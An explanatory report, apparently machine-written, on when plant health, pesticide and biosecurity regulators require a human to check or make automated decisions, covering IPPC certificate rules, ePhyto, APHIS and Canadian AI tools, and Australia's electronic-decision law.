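# Human checks on automated decisions in plant health, pesticide and biosecurity regulation

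## The decisions at stake and where automation enters them

Plant health regulation consists of the laws and inspections governments use to try to stop insects, fungi, bacteria, viruses and weeds from spreading through trade and travel. It is part of biosecurity, which also covers animal diseases and other invasive organisms. The International Plant Protection Convention (IPPC), a treaty with more than 180 parties, sets common rules. Each party runs a national plant protection organisation (NPPO), the government body that carries out the country's duties under the treaty.

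Most of the work concerns quarantine pests, which are pests of potential economic importance that are either absent from an area or present there but limited in distribution and under official control. Goods arrive in consignments, quantities that move together and, where the importing country requires it, travel under one phytosanitary certificate. The certificate is an official statement that the goods meet that country's plant health requirements. Officers are the people the law authorises to take regulatory decisions or actions for the authority, and they decide what happens to each consignment.

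Officers used to do all of this by eye and on paper. Software now reads documents, ranks risks, identifies species from photographs and, in some places, issues the decision itself. Whether a human must take responsibility for the result depends a good deal on the decision.

### One consignment of fruit, from permit to release

Importing fresh fruit into the United States takes several steps, and the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) publishes yearly counts for most of them. The American figures below come from *Strengthening Pest Exclusion at the Border*, the agency's account of fiscal year 2025.

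First, before anything is shipped, analysts assess whether a pest could travel with a particular fruit from a particular origin, how likely it is to enter, establish and spread, and what damage it would do. APHIS finished about 250 risk analyses in the year, 28 of them for import requests from foreign countries. Software helps mainly with the search for candidate pests. *Considerations for Using AI in Regulatory Decision-Making* (Corbett and Murray, 2025) describes how the Canadian Food Inspection Agency finds pests that might thrive in Canada using a self-organising map, a neural network that groups areas by the species that occur together there. The agency also scrapes sightings from iNaturalist, a public wildlife-recording site. When considering any AI method, it asks, among other things, whether it could explain and legally defend the method. A risk analysis does not itself clear fruit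 for import, but World Trade Organization rules require import restrictions to rest on scientific principles, so a mistake in the analysis carries over to every later consignment of the same fruit.

The next decision is whether to grant a permit, which certain high-risk plants and plant products need before entry. APHIS issued 26,673 import permits in the year and sent 11,873 letters that denied an application or disclaimed jurisdiction. Its new eFile system supports automated permitting for more than 60 percent of permit types and shortens a wait of two to four weeks to minutes. That percentage counts types, not permits, so the share of permits that software handles could be far higher or lower, depending on which types importers request most. APHIS does not state whether a person checks each automated permit before it is issued, though a wait of minutes leaves little time for that.

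While the fruit is in transit, a person or software checks its papers. Many countries now exchange certificates through the IPPC's ePhyto system, and software can test whether a certificate is complete and matches the permit. Older paperwork takes more effort to process. Anneberg's *Extracting unstructured data using AI for plant protection and quarantine* shows generative AI extracting text from form boxes, whatever the layout, and sorting it into rows. A mismatch in the documents can be enough to hold goods that nobody has inspected, so a misread digit has consequences. Outages also have consequences, and in January 2026 a technical update by the ePhyto service provider reduced the system's availability, according to the IPPC Secretariat's *Report of the Twentieth session of the Commission on Phytosanitary Measures* (2026), the record of the treaty's governing body.

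Only some consignments then get a physical inspection. In Great Britain, Defra's *Border Control Posts Plants and Plant Products Leaflet* explains that officials select consignments by risk, and that a trade (one commodity from one origin) with a good record may face fewer checks, though each is as rigorous as before. Software can score the risk and pick the consignments. Selection matters because a consignment that is not selected can enter on its documents alone. Release legally depends on clearance. According to the British government's *Technical questions and answers about Sanitary and Phytosanitary Controls (SPS)*, a port operator will not release goods until the inspection authority has cleared them.

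Inspection still consists largely of people looking at fruit. American inspectors examined more than 1.57 million cargo, mail and express shipments in the year and intercepted 50,441 pests. Software can flag suspicious shapes in X-ray images, as Australian border scanners do, and portable DNA tests can speed up identification. In workshop abstracts published by the European and Mediterranean Plant Protection Organization (EPPO 2025), Ben Walpole of Britain's Animal and Plant Health Agency reported that on-site tests at English border posts give usable results in under 90 minutes. His colleague Kelvin Hughes noted that although methods that work in the field have existed for decades, inspection services routinely use very few of them. A detection usually means the fruit is held until someone has identified the organism.

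An officer who intercepts an insect needs it identified to settle the legal question of whether it is a quarantine pest. APHIS identified about 103,000 intercepted pests and judged about 44,000 of them significant for quarantine. For cargo on hold, its national specialists made 86 percent of their final identifications from digital images, so an image classifier would fit into their routine with little change. The Canadian agency is building one, called Nachet, for weed seeds. Wang and Calkins (2026) expected it to cover close to 60 species by the end of March 2026 and reported 85 to 97 percent accuracy in early analysis. A human analyst needs about 1,500 hours of training to identify 300 species. Nachet is unfinished and serves Canadian exports, but the task at an import desk is much the same.

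APHIS already delegates some identifications to customs agriculture specialists. Under its Cargo Release Authority program, a specialist may release cargo after finding certain common, low-risk organisms, but only once that specialist has correctly identified the particular pest a set number of times and submitted the documentation. The same test could conceivably be applied to software, one pest at a time, but APHIS describes it only for people.

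If the organism is a quarantine pest, an officer orders the importer to treat the fruit, send it back or destroy it. American authorities issued 79,823 Emergency Action Notifications, which carry such orders. Software can help choose a treatment and, for a cold treatment, check from the temperature log whether the fruit stayed cold long enough. Issuing the order differs from these tasks because it binds the importer and may lead to the destruction of property. Babbitt, in *Artificial Intelligence at USDA and PPQ*, lists enforcement actions among the "inherently governmental functions" for which staff of the US Department of Agriculture may not use generative AI. In her account, older kinds of AI are restricted only if they affect rights or safety.

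### Pesticide approval and application

A pesticide manufacturer submits studies of its product's toxicity, residues and behaviour in soil and water, and a regulator decides whether to allow the product and on what terms. In the European Union, the Commission approves active substances and member states authorise the products that contain them. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency registers products. The terms appear on the label and can specify the crop, dose, timing, distance from water and protective clothing. A single decision to allow a product permits every later use that follows the label. Software can check that an application is complete, search the literature and predict toxicity from chemical structure.

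Pesticides are applied in the field, usually without an official taking part. A drone or camera-guided sprayer can decide where the weeds are, when to open a nozzle and how much to release. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Plant Protection* (Lepage, 2025) counts drones and robots among the tools of digital agriculture in Canada, where the federal government has announced over $4.4 billion for AI and digital research infrastructure since 2016. American law, for example, forbids pesticide use that is inconsistent with the label, so any burst of spray could be a violation. A person cannot approve each nozzle opening but can set limits beforehand and stop the machine.

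### Three ways to divide the work

The most cautious arrangement is human validation, in which a person examines the machine's output and accepts, corrects or rejects it before it takes effect. For example, Nachet flags a seed and an analyst identifies it. The value of validation depends on the person continuing to check the output carefully. The known hazard is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's wrong advice or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it.

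In other cases, a computer program makes the decision and a person can replace it. Australian biosecurity law calls the program's decision an electronic decision and treats it as the Director of Biosecurity's own. The human check is intervention, the power to stop, change or replace what a machine is doing or has decided. Because nobody has to look at the case before the program decides, this safeguard works only if somebody notices an error while a replacement decision can still do some good.

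An authority can also let the machine decide under fixed rules and have people check samples of the results. The rules normally include referral, which passes a case to a person when it meets a stated condition, such as an unfamiliar origin or a missing field. The authority can learn from the samples how often the machine errs, but sampling does little to catch an error that affects an importer or an infested crate outside the sample.

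Real systems mix these, and some fit none of them comfortably. Britain has an automatic clearance device called the Timed-Out Decision Contingency Feature, which, as its name indicates, acts when a human has not made a decision in time. *Biosecurity minister defends inland border control post decision* reports that the port health authority at Dover saw "serious biosecurity risks" in the feature. Dover had its own interest in the matter, as it was also pressing the government to designate its facility as the border post. Port health authorities also mostly check animal products and high-risk food, while a separate agency checks plants. The objection still identifies a real weakness, since under such a rule a staff shortage can lead to goods being released without a human decision.

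### Wrongful release and wrongful detention

A border check can fail by letting an infested consignment through or by stopping a clean one. Three measures describe how often these errors occur. Sensitivity is the share of infested or prohibited items that the check detects. The false alarm rate is the share of compliant items that it flags. Leakage is the share of released items that contain a pest or prohibited material.

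An invented example shows how they relate. Of 10,000 arriving consignments, 200 are infested, and the check has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a false alarm rate of 5 percent. It catches 180 infested consignments and misses 20. It also flags 490 of the 9,800 clean ones. Almost three quarters of the 670 consignments on hold are therefore clean, and 20 of the 9,330 released are infested, a leakage of about 0.2 percent. If 1,000 of the 10,000 were infested instead, leakage would rise above 1 percent even though the software performed no worse. A single accuracy figure, such as the 85 to 97 percent for Nachet, is also hard to use because it does not separate missed weeds from false alarms.

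Growers, foresters and taxpayers in the importing country pay for a wrongful release, though most of them had no part in the transaction. Exotic fruit flies give some idea of the stakes. *APHIS PPQ Releases FY25 Annual Review* (2026) reports that the American program managed 15 outbreaks in fiscal year 2025 and eradicated 10. The review does not trace the outbreaks to their causes, and an outbreak can start from a traveller's mango as well as from a cleared container.

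Wrongful detention harms the importer, the exporter and the farmer who supplied them, because fruit spoils while it is held. Neakoh Mengyi of Cameroon's agriculture ministry told the EPPO workshop that European Union notifications and destruction of consignments had at times pushed his country to suspend all mango exports. His own trapping found quarantine fruit flies in the export orchards, so those orders may well have been correct, but they show that an order can have effects far beyond one container. Importers say that delay also creates a plant health risk. NFU's *Border import controls*, from the British farmers' union, complains that checks on plants for planting are slow, costly and "pose an infection risk".

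Whether a decision can be reversed matters as much as how often it is made. An authority can revoke a permit before the fruit ships, and it can lift a hold, though this may help little if the fruit has spent a week at the wrong temperature. It can sometimes recall goods after release, but the American anti-smuggling unit carried out only four recalls in 2025, recovering 2,103 pounds of material. It cannot restore destroyed fruit or recover pesticide that has drifted into a stream, and a pest that has established itself may be eradicated or may stay for good. For these outcomes, the power to replace an automated decision afterwards is almost useless, so the human check has to come before the action. This is a reason to have a person review orders to destroy goods and, less obviously, some releases before they take effect.

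### What officials said in late 2025

The North American Plant Protection Organization (NAPPO), through which Canada, Mexico and the United States coordinate plant health, devoted the last day of its annual meeting in Ottawa, 23 October 2025, to AI. According to NAPPO's summary of the discussion (NAPPO, 2025), participants from government and industry held that human validation and intervention "remain vital" for limiting the risks of automated decisions. They saw a role for AI in initial pest identification, "confirmed by experts", and wondered whether existing procedures could settle disputes between countries over AI-driven decisions.

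A summary like this is evidence of what people in the field think prudent, but nobody at the symposium measured whether a human check catches a machine's errors. The summary gives no head count, names or vote and does not explain how the organisers merged the answers, so the sentence on human validation may reflect the view of everyone in the room or of a single table. The agenda from NAPPO (2025) allowed thirty minutes for the break-out discussion and put Babbitt's talk earlier the same day. Her slides require users of generative AI to maintain "human validation and intervention protocols", so the summary's phrase may be borrowed from her. Participants could have reached the same view independently, but the similar wording makes that hard to assume.

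NAPPO's *Transformative Applications of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Plant Protection*, a later poster for the treaty commission's session in March 2026, repeats the pressures on plant health agencies and the promising uses of AI but omits the sentence on human validation. Symposium participants had suggested a guidance document on AI, yet the 2026 work program (NAPPO, 2026) has no AI project, even on its waiting list. This is only weak evidence that NAPPO set the suggestion aside, because the executive committee endorsed the program three days before the symposium, although it later added a project on food imports for the football World Cup.

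EPPO's *13th meeting of the Panel on Phytosanitary Inspections* (2025) records that the panel, which met in The Hague on 20 and 21 November, had no specific examples of AI in use in inspection, but saw potential benefits and made AI a standing agenda item. Eight members attended, each from a different country, and EPPO has about fifty member countries, so inspectors elsewhere may be using AI without the panel's knowledge. The panel's statement also doesn't cover permits, document checks or much of the targeting that precedes inspection. At the EPPO workshop in The Hague that week, John Eivers of Ireland's agriculture department said that his country was "exploring" AI to pick out high-risk parcels, which means it was not yet in use. The Council of the European Union's *Notice of Meeting and Provisional Agenda* (2025) lists the use of AI in plant health as the first item for a videoconference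 of the EU's chief plant health officers, held four days after the panel meeting ended.

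## Decisions that treaties and plant health laws reserve for officials

Article V.2(a) of the International Plant Protection Convention allows only public officers to issue phytosanitary certificates. A computer program is not a public officer, so the treaty already requires a human role in issuing them. It is less clear how much the officer has to do personally, or whether an officer who has approved a set of rules may let a program issue certificates under them.

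Elsewhere the Convention mostly assigns work to organisations and governments. The current text dates from 1997, and its latest edition is the IPPC's *International Plant Protection Convention* (2024). Article IV makes the NPPO responsible for inspection, surveillance, treatment and pest risk analysis without specifying which staff must do them. Article VII lets an importing country refuse, detain, treat or destroy goods, also without mentioning an officer. Issuing a certificate is the only one of these tasks that the treaty gives to a particular kind of person.

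### The officer described in Article V

The treaty describes this person in one long sentence. Two International Standards for Phytosanitary Measures (ISPMs), which the treaty's governing body adopts, supply much of the detail. ISPM 12, the IPPC's *Phytosanitary certificates* (2022), covers the certificate, and ISPM 7, the IPPC's *Phytosanitary certification system* (2011), covers the organisation that produces it.

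The officer must be public, which under ISPM 12 means employed by some level of government and not by a private company. The officer need not work for the NPPO itself, so a provincial agriculture department could supply one. Software has no employer, so it cannot be the officer, and anyone arguing for automatic issuance has to treat the program as the officer's tool.

The treaty also requires the officer to be technically qualified but does not define the term. NAPPO's regional standard RSPM 8, *The Authorization of Individuals to Issue Phytosanitary Certificates* (2013), defines it for North America. A candidate must have worked in regulatory plant protection for at least a year with or under an authorised official, completed formal training and passed an examination set by the NPPO. The NPPO renews the authorisation at least every three years, after a satisfactory review or another examination.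 The international standard ISPM 7 reserves an appendix for guidelines on issuing officers, but in the 2011 edition the appendix contains only a title and a note that the text is under development.

A person is "duly authorized" when the national plant protection organization (NPPO) has given them the power to issue phytosanitary certificates. ISPM 12 counts a certificate from anyone else as fraudulent, as it does one on an unauthorised form. Such a certificate is invalid even if the fruit is clean, because the importing country relies on who issued it as well as on what it states.

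The officer acts on the NPPO's behalf and under its control. Under ISPM 7, the NPPO is legally responsible for how it uses its authority, and should check the competence of the people it authorises and guard against conflicts of interest. Its control over officers is limited, because under RSPM 8 they should refuse a certificate, without interference or fear of reprisal, when the importing country's requirements have not been met. RSPM 8 also bars officers and their close family from having a financial interest in the goods. The sensible way to reconcile the NPPO's control with the officer's independence is for the NPPO to control the procedure and the officer to decide whether to certify the consignment.

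Finally, the officer must issue the certificate "with such knowledge and information available" that importing authorities can rely on it with confidence. For each certified consignment, ISPM 7 calls for records of the inspections, tests and samples, the results, the dates and the names of the staff who did the work. An officer can decide from these records without having seen the plants.

The certificate states that the plants have been inspected or tested by official procedures and are "considered to be free" from the quarantine pests the importing country has specified. ISPM 12 explains that this means freedom from pests in numbers the procedures can detect, and that some pests will go undetected. The officer is therefore vouching for a process and its results, which helps explain why others can do so much of the work.

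### Issuing a certificate and doing the work behind it

Article V.2(a) requires inspection and related activities to be carried out "by or under the authority of" the NPPO, which allows people outside the organisation to do this work, but public officers must issue the certificates. ISPM 7 accordingly allows an NPPO to authorise non-government personnel to perform specified certification functions other than issuance. These people must be qualified and answerable to the NPPO, and they should have no conflict of interest and be under restrictions equivalent to those on government officials.

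The United States has worked this way since a rule from APHIS (2001) set standards for accrediting non-government facilities to test seed and inspect seed crops in the field. Their findings can serve as the basis for a federal certificate. APHIS's *Accreditation and Certification* describes accreditation as official recognition of proficiency in specific tasks. A private laboratory can therefore establish, for example, that a seed lot is free of a virus, but a government officer still issues the certificate.

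International guidance on using third-party entities is still developing. The IPPC's *Final Report IC Nov 2025 Meeting* (2026), from the committee that helps countries apply its standards, lists an update on this guidance as an agenda item.

If a private laboratory may do the testing, an NPPO could presumably use software for the same job under its own authority. An image classifier that examines seeds would then have roughly the same role as the laboratory, and the officer would weigh its result with the rest of the file. The conditions in ISPM 7 are harder to apply to software, however, because they assume a person with duties and interests. A program has no financial stake in a shipment, but the company that supplies or tunes it may have one. If an exporter owns the grading system whose output determines whether its own fruit counts as clean, the system is much like an inspector on the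 exporter's payroll. To apply the conflict-of-interest rule properly, an NPPO would have to find out who controls the software's settings.

RSPM 8 divides the official's task into five steps: take the request, find out what the importing country requires, tell inspectors and laboratories what to do, verify that they did it, and issue the certificate. The fourth step consists largely of comparing completed procedures with requirements. When both are coded, a program can do this quickly and probably more consistently than a person. The official can then handle the parts that are hard to code, such as an ambiguous import requirement or an inspection record that looks suspiciously free of problems.

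### What an electronic certificate changes

An electronic certificate, or ePhyto, is an XML message that the exporting country's NPPO sends to the importing country's. XML labels each item of data so that computers can read it. The message carries the same information as the paper form, including the certifying statement. Under ISPM 12, neither a form typed on a computer and printed nor a scan sent by email counts as electronic certification. A guidance appendix recommends standard codes for countries, treatments and declarations, and encryption of at least 128 bits during transmission. To change a detail, the issuing NPPO revokes the message and sends a replacement.

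A paper certificate has the officer's signature and the organisation's stamp. For an electronic one, the issuing NPPO authenticates the data, which ISPM 12 treats as equivalent to both, so a process run by the organisation replaces the individual's signature. However, only public officers may issue certificates, and the standard makes no exception for electronic ones. Under the appendix, all the standard's requirements apply to electronic certificates, and the message should include the officer's name.

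At its 2 September meeting, a North American expert group that is revising RSPM 8 took "ePhyto" to mean only sending XML across borders, not signatures or a country's internal certification process (NAPPO, *Zoom Meeting Report*, 2025). A country can therefore use ePhyto whether its officers study every file or none. The importing authority receives a name in a data field and cannot tell from the message how much that person looked at.

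Software can generate a certificate without issuing it. It can copy the exporter's details from the application, add the inspection results, insert the declaration the importing country wants and check that no field is empty. ISPM 12 allows this preparation, since sections may be completed in advance as long as the date is the date of issuance and the signature comes only after the certificate is complete. The NPPO commits itself to another government when the certificate is signed. Until then the document is a draft, and the treaty does not prevent a program from writing it.

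Countries without their own certification software can use a shared web system called GeNS. The IPPC's *Report ESG meeting May 2026* (2026) contains a proposal, discussed by the ePhyto steering group, for GeNS to alert users in the issuance screen when the inspection date is later than the certificate's issue date. The proposal suggests that a person using GeNS could at that time still issue a certificate dated before its inspection. With the alert, the software would catch the error and the user would deal with it, which is the ordinary division of labour.

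### Whether an officer can approve the rules and let a program issue

Suppose an exporter sends apples from the same packhouse to the same country every week. In January an officer approves four conditions for issuing a certificate: the packhouse inspection found no pests, an accredited laboratory's test was negative, the cold treatment log is complete, and the importing country has not changed its requirements. From then on, a program checks each consignment and, if it meets all four conditions, sends the certificate with the officer's name on it. Otherwise the program refers the case to the officer. It is debatable whether a public officer has issued a certificate that the program sends in June.

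The wording of Article V.2(a) suggests that officers must issue phytosanitary certificates themselves. It allows inspection to be done under the NPPO's authority but requires officers to carry out the issuance. Before the 1997 revision, the treaty allowed both tasks to be done by qualified officers or by others acting under their authority. The revision removed that option for issuance. The rule does not seem limited to paper certificates, because the next paragraph of the Convention provides for electronic equivalents without relaxing it. It would also be odd to require technical qualifications of officers who never apply them to a particular consignment.

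The history is weaker evidence than it first appears, though. When FAO members adopted the revision, they recorded an understanding about which officers qualified. This suggests they were worried about private certifiers, and a rule against handing the job to another person might still allow the use of a tool.

There are also reasonable arguments for the rule-based system. The treaty does not define issuance or set a minimum level of personal attention. It requires knowledge to be "available" to the officer, and a laboratory result in a database is available even if nobody opens it. The officer would rely on other people's inspections in any case. If the purpose is a document that foreign authorities can trust, fixed rules applied consistently may serve it better than an official with a long queue. RSPM 8 itself calls for officials to treat similar situations alike and to explain any deviation.

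ISPM 12 poses a difficulty for this view because an officer may sign only a completed certificate, and in January the June certificate does not yet exist. This objection is close to decisive for paper certificates. It is weaker for electronic ones, because the NPPO's authentication takes the place of the signature and a program could complete the certificate before authenticating it.

On balance, the text favours requiring an officer to decide on each certificate. The contrast between the two sentences of Article V.2(a) is hard to explain otherwise, and the regional standard refers to the official's "decision to issue a phytosanitary certificate, or not". The apple program would make that decision itself in every case it did not refer to an officer. But this reading rests on general wording, and no authority appears to have settled the matter. Neither the Convention nor the two international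 standards address a program that releases certificates on an officer's standing approval.

For now, importing countries probably decide in practice whether rule-based release of certificates is acceptable. ISPM 12 permits electronic certificates only if the importing NPPO accepts the mode of issue, the transmission and the level of security. Two trading partners could therefore agree to accept rule-based release for apples, while a third country could refuse it. If an exporter's NPPO automated release without asking the importing country, the exporter's fruit could be held at the border even if the certificate was accurate.

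Requiring a decision each time may also protect less than it seems to. An officer who approves a list of 200 completed certificates with one click has, at least formally, made a decision on each, and Article V sets no minimum time per file. The requirement does ensure that a named official could have refused each certificate before it left the country. In the apple program, that official sees only the cases that the rules were written to catch.

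### Refusing and destroying goods at import

For imports, the treaty leaves the choice of decision-maker to each country. Article VII gives the contracting party, meaning the state, the power to refuse, detain and destroy goods. The state's measures must be technically justified and no more restrictive than necessary. It must inspect goods as promptly as possible, taking into account how perishable they are, and inform the exporting country of significant failures to comply. A refusal could meet or breach these conditions whether it is automated or made by a person.

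The treaty thus requires an officer to issue a certificate, which an NPPO can revoke and replace, often before the ship arrives, but does not require one to order the destruction of goods. The reason is presumably that a country accepting a certificate must trust work done abroad by people it does not supervise, so it wants an accountable official there. When it destroys goods, it acts on its own territory under its own law, which determines whether an officer must decide or a computer program may make some decisions, as in Australia.

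Checking certificates on arrival is easier to automate than issuing them. Several of the grounds on which ISPM 12 treats a certificate as invalid can be checked mechanically, such as missing information, an expired period of validity or wording that departs from the model. Others, such as false or misleading information, may require an investigation and help from the exporting country's NPPO. According to the IPPC's *Compiled comments for* (2025), China proposed a common format for certificate numbers during the consultation on revising ISPM 12, partly so that computers could recognise, compare and verify certificates automatically.

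### The revisions under way

Both of the main documents on certificates are open for revision, so the revisions could in principle resolve the question of automatic issuance. For ISPM 12, this would be slow. The North American group estimated in September 2025 that the whole project might take five to seven years. The treaty's governing body added the revision to its work programme in April 2024 with top priority, and the Standards Committee approved a draft specification for consultation in May 2025, according to the IPPC's *Draft specification for ISPM* (2025). A specification only tells a group of experts what to write about. The draft came before the committee again in November 2025 for revision and approval, as the agenda in the IPPC's *Report SC 2025 Nov* (2026) shows. In May 2026 the ePhyto steering group was still collecting technical proposals.

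Under the draft specification, the experts would review signatures, QR codes and other ways to authenticate a certificate, along with periods of validity, re-export and the use of paper and electronic forms together. Governments and regional bodies submitted 145 numbered comments in September 2025. In the IPPC's compilation, Australia observes that very few certificates now appear on security paper and that many countries issue them electronically with only a PDF as output. It also points out that ISPM 12 has no guidance on electronic signatures for certificates that do not arrive as XML. The United Kingdom warns against assuming that every country will accept a QR code in place of a signature. EPPO wants the revision to make clear that a printout from ePhyto is not a valid certificate, while a Latin American regional workshop wants criteria under which a printed ePhyto would stay valid.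 South Korea and others ask for a contingency plan in case the system fails, and it did partly fail a few months later.

All of this concerns how a recipient can tell that a certificate is genuine. A certificate can pass every authentication test under discussion even if no person read it before it was sent. None of the comments addresses whether a program may issue a certificate without a person's decision. Perhaps governments think the existing rule on public officers settles this, or perhaps few of them are close enough to automatic issuance for the question to have come up.

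The revision of RSPM 8 is moving faster. NAPPO's *Zoom Meeting Report* (2025) on the expert group's December meeting gives the end of 2026 as the target, and NAPPO's *Country consultation 2026* (2026) invited comments from 28 July to 28 September. The deadline for American stakeholders was 7 September, according to APHIS's *Draft Plant Health Standards*. The expert group had agreed to focus on the certifying official's assessment, whether the certificate is paper or electronic.

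The draft, NAPPO's *The Authorization of Individuals to Issue Phytosanitary Certificates* (2026), covers the skills and authority that officials need "to approve and sign" certificates, where the 2013 standard has only "to sign". The added verb makes it harder to regard the signature as a formality that a system could apply on someone's behalf. The change may only be tidier wording, since the draft has no provision on software that issues certificates and barely changes the sentence on the official's decision to issue or refuse them.

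Another change works in the opposite direction, perhaps unintentionally. Under the 2013 standard, an official who has performed no certification for more than two years cannot issue certificates, and needs 60 days of practical experience and further training to start again. An official who spent several years supervising a program like the one for apples could lose the authority to issue certificates if supervision did not count as performing certification. The draft drops the two-year and 60-day figures and lets each NPPO set its own procedure for keeping officials authorised, such as requiring a minimum number of certificates a year.

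## Australian laws that let a computer program decide

The International Plant Protection Convention lets each country choose who refuses, treats or destroys goods at its border. In Australia, section 541A of the Biosecurity Act 2015, in force since 2 March 2021, allows a computer program to make decisions that the Act otherwise gives to a biosecurity officer. The Director of Biosecurity, who heads the agriculture department, chooses which decisions to automate. The power is broad enough to cover the treatment and destruction of goods, but the Director's 2023 rules use it only to send questions and requests for documents to ships.

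### How section 541A works

The section's wording comes from the Parliament of Australia's *Agriculture Legislation Amendment (Streamlining Administration) Act 2021* (2021). Before a program can make decisions, the Director of Biosecurity must make a determination, a legislative instrument that lists the provisions under which the program may decide, the classes of people who may use it and the conditions they must meet. The Director must also arrange for the program to run "under the Director of Biosecurity's control". The section does not define control, but it presumably means control over the program's rules and over who can change them, since requiring the Director to look at each case would defeat the purpose of automating decisions. If a private supplier could change the rules without the department's agreement, the program would be hard to describe as under the Director's control.

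Under subsections (3) and (4), the Director must take reasonable steps to ensure that electronic decisions are consistent with the objects of the Act, which are mainly to manage biosecurity risks and meet Australia's international obligations. The Director must also take reasonable steps to ensure that each decision rests on grounds on which an officer could have made it. Because both duties require only reasonable steps, one bad decision does not prove a breach. The words "could have" also make the second requirement easy to meet. If an officer could lawfully have either questioned a ship or left it alone, either choice by the program meets the requirement, even if most officers would have questioned the ship.

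Subsection (4) also allows an electronic decision "without any state of mind being formed". Some of the Act's powers depend on what an officer thinks. For example, an officer may demand documents from a person only if the officer suspects on reasonable grounds that the person has them. A program does not form suspicions, so without this provision a ship's operator could argue that an automated demand had no legal force. Subsection (4) removes that argument for every electronic decision, however much the power depends on an officer's judgement.

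Subsection (5) attributes the decision to the Director, "as if the Director of Biosecurity were a biosecurity officer". Although the Director will usually know nothing of the case, this gives the affected person an identifiable official who must give any reasons the law requires and whose decision a court can review. The plant health treaty has no comparable rule for phytosanitary certificates, which is partly why it is hard to say who has issued a certificate that a program sends.

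Under subsection (7), an officer may replace an electronic decision after concluding that it conflicts with the Act's objects or that a different decision would suit the case better. The second ground is wide enough to cover almost any disagreement. Under subsection (8), if an officer or the Director has already made a decision about the same thing, a later electronic decision has no effect to the extent that it conflicts with the earlier one. This protection is automatic, whereas replacing an electronic decision under subsection (7) depends on an officer noticing it and doubting it.

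### The decisions that Parliament made eligible

The Director can choose only from a list in subsection (9). The list covers nearly all of the Act's chapters on goods, conveyances and ballast water, as well as negative pratique (the withholding of a ship's or aircraft's health clearance), some permissions, and the withholding of goods that are subject to a charge. Judging by the section titles in the Parliament of Australia's *Biosecurity Act 2015* (2015), a determination could authorise a program to require goods to be treated (section 133), exported (section 135) or destroyed (section 136), or to issue the notice that releases them from biosecurity control (section 163).

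There are few exclusions. A program cannot define which incidents importers must report, choose the ports and airports where goods and conveyances may first arrive, or grant exemptions from the ballast water rules. Most of the excluded provisions seem to concern general rules and exceptions rather than decisions about a single consignment. The list also leaves out almost all of the chapter on human health, so a program cannot order a person into isolation.

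It is unclear whether a computer program may decide on import permits. Section 541A covers decisions that a biosecurity officer may or must make, whereas section 179 is titled "Director of Biosecurity may grant permit", which suggests that permits are ineligible. On the other hand, permits fall within the chapter on goods, and no exclusion mentions them. The excluded sections 154 and 280 also give powers to the Director, and Parliament would not have needed to exclude them if all such powers were already outside the scheme.

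The Act therefore does not require a person to make the decision to destroy goods. If the Director added section 136 to a determination, an officer could still replace the program's decision, but only until someone carried out the order. The current protections are that the Director has not added the section and that either house of Parliament could disallow, or cancel, a determination that included it.

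The same 2021 statute added section 20A to the Imported Food Control Act 1992, but here Parliament itself named the decisions a program may make. A program may issue food control certificates and inspection advices, and may decide how to deal with food that officials have identified as failing. The head of the department needs no further instrument before using a program for these decisions, whereas the biosecurity law would require another determination first. The head can delegate the power to arrange for a program only to a senior executive. The duties and the power to substitute a decision are nearly the same as in section 541A.

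### The four powers in the 2023 Determination

The first use of section 541A in this form came nearly three years later. The Director of Biosecurity's *Biosecurity (Electronic Decisions) Determination 2023* (2023), registered on 15 December of that year, names four powers, all for obtaining information about a conveyance, which in the Act means an aircraft, vessel, vehicle or train. The penalties are in penalty units, sums that federal law uses to scale fines.

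| Provision | Conveyances covered | What the program may require | Penalty for not complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 195(2) | Aircraft or vessel with a pre-arrival report | Answers or written information | Up to two years in prison, 120 penalty units or both; or a civil penalty of 120 units |
| 195(3) | Aircraft or vessel with a pre-arrival report | Documents | As for 195(2) |
| 200(1) | Conveyance under biosecurity control | Answers or written information | Civil penalty of 300 units |
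| 201(1) | Conveyance under biosecurity control | Documents | Civil penalty of 300 units |

The list includes no provision on goods. This determination does not let a program decide to hold, treat, release or destroy a consignment, or order anyone to treat a ship.

Seven classes of people may use the program: biosecurity officers, other employees of the department, its contractors, registered ship agents, ships' masters, airlines and aircraft operators, and anyone else in charge of a conveyance or acting for such a person. All of them need a unique identifier from the department. Ships' masters are users, even though the program decides what to demand from them, because it acts on information that they or their agents enter. Users must therefore be satisfied, on reasonable grounds, that the information is true and correct, and must enter it accurately.

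Under the ordinary power, an officer has to suspect something before making a demand. When the program makes the demand, nobody has to suspect anything, but the person entering the facts has to be satisfied that they are right. This is a poor substitute for an officer's suspicion, because an agent who vouches for a ship's last port of call has no view on whether the department has grounds to ask for more.

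The text of the determination has not changed since December 2023. The Federal Register of Legislation's *Biosecurity (Electronic Decisions) Determination 2023* (2023) page lists that version as the latest and the determination as in force. The register also gives 1 April 2034 as the date it will lapse under the rule that ends most legislative instruments after about ten years. However, the Director could extend automation through a separate instrument, so the unchanged text is only partial evidence that the list of automated decisions has stayed the same.

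### One ship's clearance

The Director of Biosecurity's *Replacement Explanatory Statement* (2024), the official commentary on the determination, describes the program in enough detail to trace how it would handle an imaginary cargo ship. The ship is due in Australia in January from a country with the brown marmorated stink bug, a crop pest that hides in vessels and cargo.

The ship's agent first submits a pre-arrival report. The program is the only electronic way to do this for commercial vessels arriving from abroad. It compares the report with its seasonal pest criteria: vessel type, pest, arrival date and whether the ship is coming from a country on the risk list. In the Director's example, the stink bug season ran from 1 September 2022 to 30 April 2023. A ship arriving in January from a listed country meets the criteria, so the program sends a Seasonal Pest Questionnaire. Sending the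 questionnaire is an electronic decision under section 195(2), and any demand for documents is an electronic decision under section 195(3).

An officer then reads the answers before the ship reaches port and decides whether to do anything further. The program plays no part in that decision, which may involve other powers under the Act.

Suppose two crew members fall ill after the ship has entered Australian territory and come under biosecurity control. The master must submit a Human Health Update to the department as soon as practicable. If the master declares signs of a listed human disease in the update, the program sends a Human Health Questionnaire under section 200(1) and requires documents such as the medical log under section 201(1). An officer again assesses the replies.

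Suppose the agent had mistakenly entered an impossible arrival date in the pre-arrival report. The entry would not satisfy the program's rules, so the program would not process the decision automatically and staff would have to investigate. This is in substance a referral, although the Director does not use the word. The program only has to detect that it cannot proceed and does not have to work out the right date.

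A plausible mistake is harder to catch. If the agent typed 3 May instead of 3 January, the date would be valid but outside the season, so the program would apply its rule correctly and send no questionnaire. Its data check would miss the error, because it catches only entries that break a rule. An officer might still spot the discrepancy when looking at the ship's papers, and the operator has a legal duty to correct information it finds to be wrong.

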